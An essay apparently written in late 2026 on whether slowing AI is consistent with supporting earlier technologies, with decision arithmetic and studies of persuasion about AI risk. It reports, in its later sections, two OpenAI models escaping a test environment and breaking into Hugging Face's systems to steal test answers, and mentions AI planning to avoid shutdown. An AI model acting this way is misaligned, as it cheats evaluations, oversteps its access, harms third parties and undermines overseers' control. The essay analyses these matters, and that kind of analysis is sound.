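In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022), who leads the surveys of AI researchers, disputes the assumption that restraining a valuable technology would be radical or impossible. She lists technologies that she thinks people have slowed for safety or ethical reasons, including nuclear energy, GM food, fracking, geoengineering and human cloning. Biologists paused some early experiments on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, and then agreed on guidelines. Countries with quite different cultures have often adopted similar limits, which she takes as evidence against the idea that competition always prevents restraint.

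Andreessen could cite many of the same examples as mistakes. One of Grace's examples is that American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. She acknowledges that some of the caution was probably excessive. Her examples are good evidence that societies *can* hold a technology back, but whether they should hold back AI depends on how dangerous it is. She argues that if advanced AI is very likely to destroy the world, leaving it out of a technological utopia is no more Luddite than leaving out radioactive toothpaste.

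Buterin's view is closer to Andreessen's. He believes the benefits of technology have been enormous and even a decade of delay can do great harm. The world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic show up as dips in charts of life expectancy, but the long-term rise is far larger. He says one version of a civilisation's technology often causes a problem that the next version fixes. London's air improved for decades after the deadly smog of 1952, and the ozone layer is recovering. He insists that none of this happened automatically, because people had to notice the damage, agree on what to do and pay for it.

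He makes an exception for AI because he sees it as a new type of mind that could overtake human intelligence. He compares its arrival with humans surpassing monkeys, and thinks a superintelligent AI that turned against humanity might leave no survivors to build the next version. He proposes steering technology towards defence and away from concentrated power, rather than accelerating it without restriction or halting it altogether.

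He and Andreessen disagree about whether people will be able to correct their mistakes with AI. If they will, the record of earlier technologies is encouraging, and delay mainly postpones benefits. If a single failure could be final, that record offers little reassurance, because only a species that had survived all its inventions could look back on them. The record doesn't show that AI is an exception either. Whether it is depends on what AI systems can do and how well people can control them.

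### AI company employees in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the statement does not ask any company to slow down now, and that a policy expert who had talked to many of the signers said they did not want a pause.

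The GitHub user akrolsmir copied the list that day, when it had 1,134 signatures (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). Anthropic employees accounted for 533 of them, or 47%. Signatories chose to take part, and some may have followed their employer or friends, so the list can't show what share of AI workers agree. The statement also didn't cover nuclear reactors, genetically modified crops or vaccines.

The signers' comments show that people with different outlooks can make the same request. A data scientist at Meta thought good outcomes were most likely but the risk of catastrophe was high enough to prepare for. An OpenAI employee working on robotics wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advanced. An Anthropic manager saw nothing to lose from slowing down collectively. Another Meta employee called the treaty that protects the ozone layer an inspiring model,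 so people can cite past technologies to argue for restraint as well as against it.

One signer, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, fits the pro-technology description by his own account. In *Import AI 431*, Clark (2025) says that he worked as a technology journalist because technology fascinated him, and that he came to his fears about AI reluctantly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), similarly recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he started out as a biologist hoping to find better treatments for disease, and joined the AI field in 2014 because he thought AI would become the best way to speed up that work. He still expects incredible benefits from AI, but says the size of the risks depends on how people build and govern it.

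Wanting AI "slowed" covers several positions. Amodei, for example, called for pacing in September 2026 and in November proposed legislation that would provide for outside testing and let the government block risky training. Yet he opposes a general pause, partly because he thinks America's adversaries would carry on.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can make the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to pace and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would bend the rules to their own advantage. These objections don't depend on whether Amodei likes technology, but they are reasons to be careful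 about treating a chief executive's proposal as evidence of his private beliefs.

It may look odd to ask for a slowdown while still building AI. A simple game that Grace describes shows how both can make sense. Two players each decide whether to build, which costs 1 unit. If either builds, there is a 50% chance that both lose 10 units. If they escape disaster, a lone builder takes 10 units from the other player. The average results are:

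- If neither builds, both get 0.
- If one builds alone, the builder gets −1 and the other gets −10.
- If both build, each gets −6.

Each player should build if they expect the other to build, since −6 is better than −10, and hold back if they expect the other to hold back, since 0 is better than −1. At these odds, both players would welcome a joint halt, but neither would start one alone. If the chance of disaster were below 45%, building would be better whatever the other player did. The numbers are invented, but they show why someone might keep working at an AI company and still want governments to make a joint slowdown possible.

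### When supporting one technology commits a person to another

Supporting nuclear power commits someone to supporting AI only if their reason applies equally to AI. A person who believes society should never restrict a useful invention can't consistently ask for limits on AI. But few supporters of nuclear power want unlicensed reactors, and asking AI developers to pass safety tests before they proceed is a similar standard.

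Some reasons for slowing AI are hard to reconcile with support for earlier technologies. Anyone who objects to AI only because it will replace workers has to explain why they don't object to the tractor, which replaced farm workers. They might answer that AI will replace workers faster or in far more occupations, but they would need evidence for that.

The arithmetic of delay shows how one rule can give opposite answers. Suppose that delaying a technology costs *C* lives by postponing its benefits, and lowers the probability of a disaster that would kill *L* people by *d*. Delay saves lives on balance if

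*d* × *L* > *C*

If a year without new reactors caused 10,000 deaths from coal pollution, and the worst reactor accident would kill 50,000 people, the delay would need to cut the chance of that accident by at least 20 percentage points to be worthwhile. If a year's delay to AI caused a million deaths, but an AI disaster would kill all 8 billion people alive, the delay would need to cut the chance of disaster by only 0.0125 percentage points, or one chance in 8,000.

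These figures are also invented, but they show a gap in Andreessen's argument. Even if he is right that slowing AI would cause a million deaths, the slowdown could still prevent more deaths than it caused. To rule that out, he would need to show that delay does little to reduce the risk. Grace lists several reasons why delay might do little. Less careful developers might take the lead, safety researchers might learn most from advanced systems, and AI might help prevent other catastrophes. If such effects were large enough, *d* would be negative and delay would make disaster more likely.

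The formula is also easy to abuse. With 8 billion lives at stake, even a far-fetched story about extinction can seem to justify stopping almost anything. Supporters of a slowdown therefore need evidence that AI could cause such a disaster and that waiting would help. Opponents of earlier technologies also called them special cases, pointing to waste that stays radioactive for thousands of years or modified genes that could spread in the wild.

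The case for treating AI differently has to rest on specific differences. An operator can shut down a reactor and a regulator can withdraw a vaccine, but a developer can't recall a model that people have already copied. A reactor accident can ruin a region, but one AI system can run in many places at once. An AI system might also plan to avoid being shut down, which a reactor can't do. Rapid progress in AI is another concern, because institutions need time to notice and correct mistakes. According to Amodei, AI models took four years to go from barely writing coherent code to doing most of the programming at leading AI companies.

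None of these differences applies fully to every AI system. A company can switch off a model it runs only on its own computers, and a program that reads medical scans has no obvious way to seize power. Someone could therefore support medical AI, nuclear power and GM crops while opposing the race to automate AI research.

An incident in July 2026 gave both sides evidence about whether people can control AI. Nolan reports that two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. Three years earlier, Hanson had written in Quillette that AI systems were not yet powerful enough to harm people and that society could deal with problems once it understood them better. The break-in undermines his first claim. But Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, and OpenAI deactivated the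 unreleased model involved, so people did correct this mistake.

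## What the evidence implies for persuasion

Suppose someone who wants faster AI development learns that her opponent is an egalitarian who once marched against a nuclear reactor. Even if those facts predicted his view of AI perfectly, they wouldn't make it false. Whether AI systems could escape human control depends on how the systems behave and how well people can restrain them, not on his values. Judging a claim by how someone came to believe it is what philosophers call the *genetic fallacy*. If worldview predicts worry about AI, it also predicts lack of worry, so the same argument would discredit her view as much as his.

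Motives matter when a speaker asks people to take a claim on trust. Suppose a listener thinks a new model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and an engineer warns that it is dangerous. If the engineer would give that warning about nine in ten dangerous models and three in ten safe ones, the listener's estimate should rise from 50% to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. If the listener then learns that the engineer's politics would lead him to warn about nine in ten models of either kind, the warning carries no information, and the estimate should return to 50%. It should not fall lower, because a biased warning is not evidence of safety. If the engineer publishes his test results, other people can check them whatever his politics.

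A person's record on earlier technologies can count against their judgment only if they made predictions that failed. Someone who opposed a reactor because it cost too much has not been proved wrong about radiation. Pointing to an opponent's motives therefore does not help settle the argument about AI, and in the vaccine experiment, an article that mocked one side's beliefs widened the divide.

### Balanced information can divide people

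Many scientists hope that accurate information will settle a dispute before opposing camps form. *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2008) describes an online experiment that tested this hope in December 2006 with 1,862 American adults. Over 80% of them had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology. About 1,500 read only a short definition of it. The other 350 or so also read a paragraph on possible benefits, such as new treatments for disease, and another on possible harms, such as breathing in dangerous particles.

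Participants then compared the risks and benefits on a four-point scale. The table gives average scores, and higher scores are more favourable to nanotechnology.

| Worldview | Definition only | Balanced information | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualist | 2.65 | 2.81 | +0.16 |
| Egalitarian individualist | 2.56 | 2.60 | +0.04 |
| Egalitarian communitarian | 2.73 | 2.57 | −0.16 |
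| Hierarchical communitarian | 2.63 | 2.47 | −0.16 |

The information barely changed the overall average because these shifts cancelled out. According to Lord's summary of the experiment, egalitarian communitarians were the most worried group, but in these figures hierarchical communitarians were slightly more worried. Individualism seems to have divided people more than hierarchy did.

The effect is small and imprecise. Hierarchical individualists became 0.32 points more favourable relative to egalitarian communitarians. If individual answers had a standard deviation of about 0.9 and each type made up a quarter of the sample, the margin of error would be about 0.3 points in either direction. The researchers also used one-tailed tests, which make it easier for a difference in the predicted direction to count as significant. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that balanced information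 can divide people by worldview, but it gives a poor estimate of how much.

The nanotechnology experiment also casts doubt on the idea that learning about a technology makes people like it. Among participants who read only a definition of nanotechnology, 81% of those already familiar with it expected more benefit than risk, compared with 47% of the rest. But the familiar group also worried less about nuclear power, GM food, the internet and even gay marriage, which reading about nanotechnology can't explain. People new to nanotechnology did not become more favourable on average after reading the balanced text.

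### Pairing facts with a congenial meaning

As a remedy, Kahan's group proposed presenting evidence along with a sign that people can accept it without betraying their values. Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues tested this in *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment* on about 1,500 Americans and 1,500 English people. All of them read an article that the researchers had put together from real papers. It reported that carbon dioxide would stay in the atmosphere longer than scientists had thought and that planned limits on emissions would not prevent disaster.

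Before the article, each participant read one of three news stories. In one, scientists called for stricter limits on emissions. In another, they called for more investment in *geoengineering*, large-scale technology to offset climate change, such as spraying clouds so they reflect more sunlight. The control group read about traffic lights. The researchers expected hierarchical individualists to like the geoengineering story because it treats climate change as a problem that human ingenuity can solve.

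Hierarchical individualists rated the climate article 0.17 standard deviations more valid after the geoengineering story than after the emissions story, while egalitarian communitarians rated it 0.20 less valid. The gap between them was therefore about 0.37 smaller, but more than half of that difference came from lower ratings by egalitarian communitarians, who usually accept climate science. The gap was still about as wide as in the control group, so the geoengineering story avoided the extra division that the emissions story caused but didn't reduce the existing division. It also didn't significantly narrow the two groups' disagreement about the risks of climate change.

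Kahan and Rejeski (2009), in *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication*, report that emphasising consumer products made individualists see more benefit in nanotechnology but made egalitarians and communitarians see more risk. Emphasising its use in monitoring pollution had the opposite effect. A message meant to appeal to both sides, which described how companies could profit from using nanotechnology to clean up the environment, did not reduce the division.

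Some reassuring messages backfired. Participants who read that nanotechnology could help against biological weapons or arsenic in groundwater came to see nanotechnology as riskier, perhaps because the examples made them anxious. A company that promotes AI as a defence against engineered pandemics might make AI seem riskier in the same way.

Changing who made the argument worked better. When fictional experts argued about nanotechnology, people tended to side with the one whose values seemed closest to their own, whatever that expert's position. When each side included experts with varied values, participants with different worldviews moved closer together. For AI, this suggests that a debate between a conservative who wants a slowdown and a liberal who doesn't might divide the audience less than the usual pairing. But Kahan and Rejeski warn that the method needs field tests with real experts.

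### Arguments that move both sides

Readers of a balanced text can choose which half to believe, but when people hear a case for only one side, those with opposing views often move in the same direction. Smithsonian Magazine describes a 2025 study in which voters chatted for about six minutes with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. After talking to the pro-Harris chatbot, Trump supporters moved almost four points towards her and Harris supporters favoured her more strongly. Harris supporters who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot moved more than two points towards him. These shifts suggest that people don't use arguments only to defend their own group.

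In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) found something similar for AI. In late 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read a fictitious political statement about automation and AI, while a control group read none. In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. That share was 6.7 percentage points higher among people who read that the technology would destroy jobs and worsen working conditions, 4.0 points higher among those who read a balanced statement, and 2.6 points lower among those who read an optimistic one.

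The optimistic and pessimistic statements each had more effect on people who had started out with the opposite view. This may be partly because someone who already wants intervention can't switch to wanting it. Battiston and colleagues grouped people by their earlier beliefs about the technology, not by cultural worldview, so their results don't contradict the nanotechnology experiment.

Changing people's opinions also did not make them more active. In the control group, 45% were willing to sign a petition about the technology, and reading the optimistic or balanced statement lowered that figure by about 3 percentage points. Only about 3% of all participants actually signed one.

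People can also move in the same direction without getting much closer to agreement. Suppose one person puts the chance that AI is dangerous at 20% and another puts it at 70%, and both see evidence that is twice as likely if AI is dangerous. By Bayes' rule, their estimates should rise to 33% and 82%, which narrows the gap between them only from 50 points to 49. Such evidence could help a campaigner who wants more people to take AI risk seriously, but it would do little to end the dispute.

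### Messages about AI risk

Campaigners disagree about whether to talk to the public about extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue against it in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages, drawn from a pool of 18, and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk came last.

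The study shows which messages people prefer, but not which ones change their minds, because it had no control group and did not compare opinions before and after people saw the messages. People may choose a message about jobs because they already agree with it, in which case it would change few of their opinions. A message about extinction could rank last and still change more opinions.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports answers from 89 people surveyed before and after hearing the extinction argument at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes and then discussed counterarguments for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at the university. On average, respondents' estimates of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose by 6 percentage points, to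 57%.

| Familiarity with the topic before the event | People | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | −4 points |

The pattern makes sense, because people who already know an argument have less to learn from hearing it again. But only two of the ten experts changed their answers, so their figure means little. The study also had no control group, its participants had chosen to attend a talk about extinction, and Soares and Kestin wrote the report on their own event. Some people may have raised their estimates out of politeness to the speaker. The results suggest the argument can persuade interested newcomers, but they don't show that it would persuade people who would never go to such a talk.

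A real incident may persuade people who distrust predictions. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which participants gave their reactions to a script as they heard it. In July, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, they no longer dismissed catastrophic risks as fearmongering.

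Engagious published no sample size or measure of the effect, and it changed more than one thing between rounds. The August script also admitted that the risks sounded like science fiction, and argued that AI is "dehumanizing" instead of saying it makes people dumber. Even so, the finding fits the 2023 forecasting debate, in which some sceptics said they distrust long theoretical arguments. The break-in gives them something other than theory to consider.

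Talking about catastrophe doesn't seem to distract people from AI's present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, according to DIZH, a digital research initiative in Zurich. Participants' concern about current problems remained high even after they read dramatic warnings.

There is much less evidence on comparisons with older technologies. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews how writers compare AI with nuclear technology and finds that they often do so for purposes that don't depend on the two being similar. But a comparison can be popular with writers without persuading readers, and no experiment seems to have measured whether this one changes opinions of AI. It could easily divide people, reassuring those who think regulators made reactors safe and alarming those who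 remember Chernobyl. Comparing AI with nuclear weapons might have a different effect.

Researchers could test this by first recording people's views on nuclear power and nuclear weapons, then randomly assigning them to read the same case for AI regulation with a comparison to nuclear power, a comparison to nuclear weapons, or no comparison. *Chernobyl. Fukushima. Indian Point?* (Boscarino, 2016) is a precedent for the method. It used a survey of 2,544 American adults to study how analogies affect attitudes to nuclear power.

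### One open conversation and eight weeks of hints

None of these AI tests shows how long an effect lasts, because they all measured opinions straight after the message. They also guaranteed that people would receive it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) examined persuasion without that guarantee, on the subject of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone.

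Researchers built a chatbot, had 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota use it for four weeks, and then randomly divided them into groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot subtly argued against each participant's position on basic income whenever a conversation offered a natural opening, such as a question about jobs or money. The other groups used an unmodified chatbot. At the end of the eight weeks, participants in one of these other groups each had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their position.

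| Treatment | Effect on the three-question scale | Effect on support for $1,500 a month | 95% confidence interval for support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 point | −1.6 to 3.7 points |
| One open conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 points | 16.9 to 24.9 points |

The covert arguments often failed to reach people. Four in ten participants in that group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. When the chatbot brought it up, it typically used 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Participants whose earlier conversations suggested the most openings received over twice as many persuasive messages as those with the fewest, but their opinions changed no more.

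Two of these findings probably carry over to AI risk. A sustained argument is likely to work better than many passing mentions, and reaching people may be harder than persuading them. If a conversation moved opinion by 21 points but only one adult in twenty had it, national opinion would change by about 1 point, which polls might not detect.

The 21-point figure probably won't carry over to AI risk. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm views about it, and they expect smaller effects on more polarised issues. AI has become more partisan since 2025. People may also find it easier to change their minds about a payment they might receive than about whether a technology could kill everyone. The experiment doesn't show whether a chatbot that warns about AI would seem unusually credible, because it is arguing against its own industry, or absurd.

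The lasting effect may also be smaller, since the researchers measured the 21 points immediately after the conversation. In a separate test on the same platform, a chatbot that gave a positive view of social media moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, of which 0.10, or about 60%, remained three weeks later. If the open conversation's effect on opinions about basic income faded at the same rate, it would fall from 0.36 to about 0.22.

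Formats other than conversation may have less effect to begin with. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two experiments with 19,145 participants that chatbots were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. A leaflet about AI risk can't answer a reader's objection, so it probably won't work as well as a conversation.

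### How much tailoring can add

If attitudes to nuclear power and AI correlate at 0.3, a campaigner who sends different messages about AI to supporters and opponents of nuclear power would find 60% of people on the expected side of the median for AI, compared with 50% by chance.

Suppose a message that suits a person's view of AI moves them by 6 points and one that doesn't moves them by 2. Sending the two messages at random would move people by 4 points on average. Choosing by nuclear attitude would give 60% of people the message that suits them, for an average of 4.4 points (0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 2). Knowing everyone's view of AI would raise the average to 6, so the nuclear question provides only a fifth of the possible gain over random assignment. A single message that moved everyone by 5 points would work better than choosing by nuclear attitude and would require no individual data.

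Targeting by nuclear attitude is even less attractive if the wrong message backfires, as emphasising consumer products did in the nanotechnology research. If the right message moves people 5 points towards the campaigner's view and the wrong one moves them 5 points away, targeting produces an average gain of 1 point and moves four people in ten away from that view.

Studies that measured the effect of targeting also found only modest gains, according to Velez and colleagues. They cite a 2023 study in which the value of targeting depended on the issue. Messages chosen at random and messages chosen for their expected effect both moved opinion on basic income, but only the targeted messages clearly shifted opinion on an immigration policy.

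Targeting helps only when different audiences respond best to different messages. In the study by Trippenbach and colleagues, messages about jobs and children beat those about existential risk in every demographic group. But messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest people, and messages about inequality did best among people aged 25 to 34. Even so, a campaigner can find out someone's age more easily than their opinion of nuclear reactors, and can learn more about their view of AI by asking about AI.

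### Explaining and exploiting

Some tailoring is just good explanation. The conservatives in Engagious' focus groups distrusted "more regulation" in general but were more receptive to specific measures, such as requiring companies to be able to turn off their AI in a crisis. Some conservative men worried that China would not restrain itself if the United States did, and most of those men supported a binding international agreement. Describing the measures and the agreement to them answers a real question about the policy, while telling them that all true conservatives support it would appeal to their identity and leave the question unanswered.

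One way to tell the difference is to ask whether a message would still work if its audience knew why the campaigner chose it. A conservative who learns that a campaigner mentioned China because conservatives worry about China has no reason to feel cheated, if what they heard was true. The covert chatbot does worse on this test. Although nobody had told its users what it was doing, they were more likely than the control group to think it was biased and trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

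The geoengineering experiment is a harder case. People judged the climate article's validity differently depending on whether they had read the geoengineering story or the emissions story. Yet independent scientists relied on the article in both stories, so neither gave readers more reason to trust it. Kahan and his co-authors reply that the aim is to remove hostile associations so that people can consider the evidence openly, not to win them over to a conclusion. That defence is fair if the communicator believes geoengineering deserves discussion, but not if they mention it only to make people who like technology more receptive.

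Trippenbach and colleagues recommend a strategy that raises a similar problem. They hope that concern about jobs and children will create public demand for policies that also reduce catastrophic risks. The strategy is honest if the policies would protect workers and children, but otherwise the campaign would be using people's support for one goal to achieve another.

They also recommend vivid stories of present harm, such as the suicides of teenagers who had used chatbots, however common such cases are. They acknowledge that these stories can make people overestimate how often such deaths happen. A campaign that relies on this effect leaves its audience with a false belief, even if every story is true. Campaigners could avoid the problem by saying how common the harm is, as far as anyone knows. Likewise, an honest account of the Hugging Face break-in would include the fact that the company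 detected and contained it.

Campaigners may have little need to hide their main concern. In the first round of Engagious' focus groups, participants supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A campaigner who mainly fears extinction could therefore say so, explain what the same policies would do about nearer-term harms, and let the audience decide which reason matters to them.
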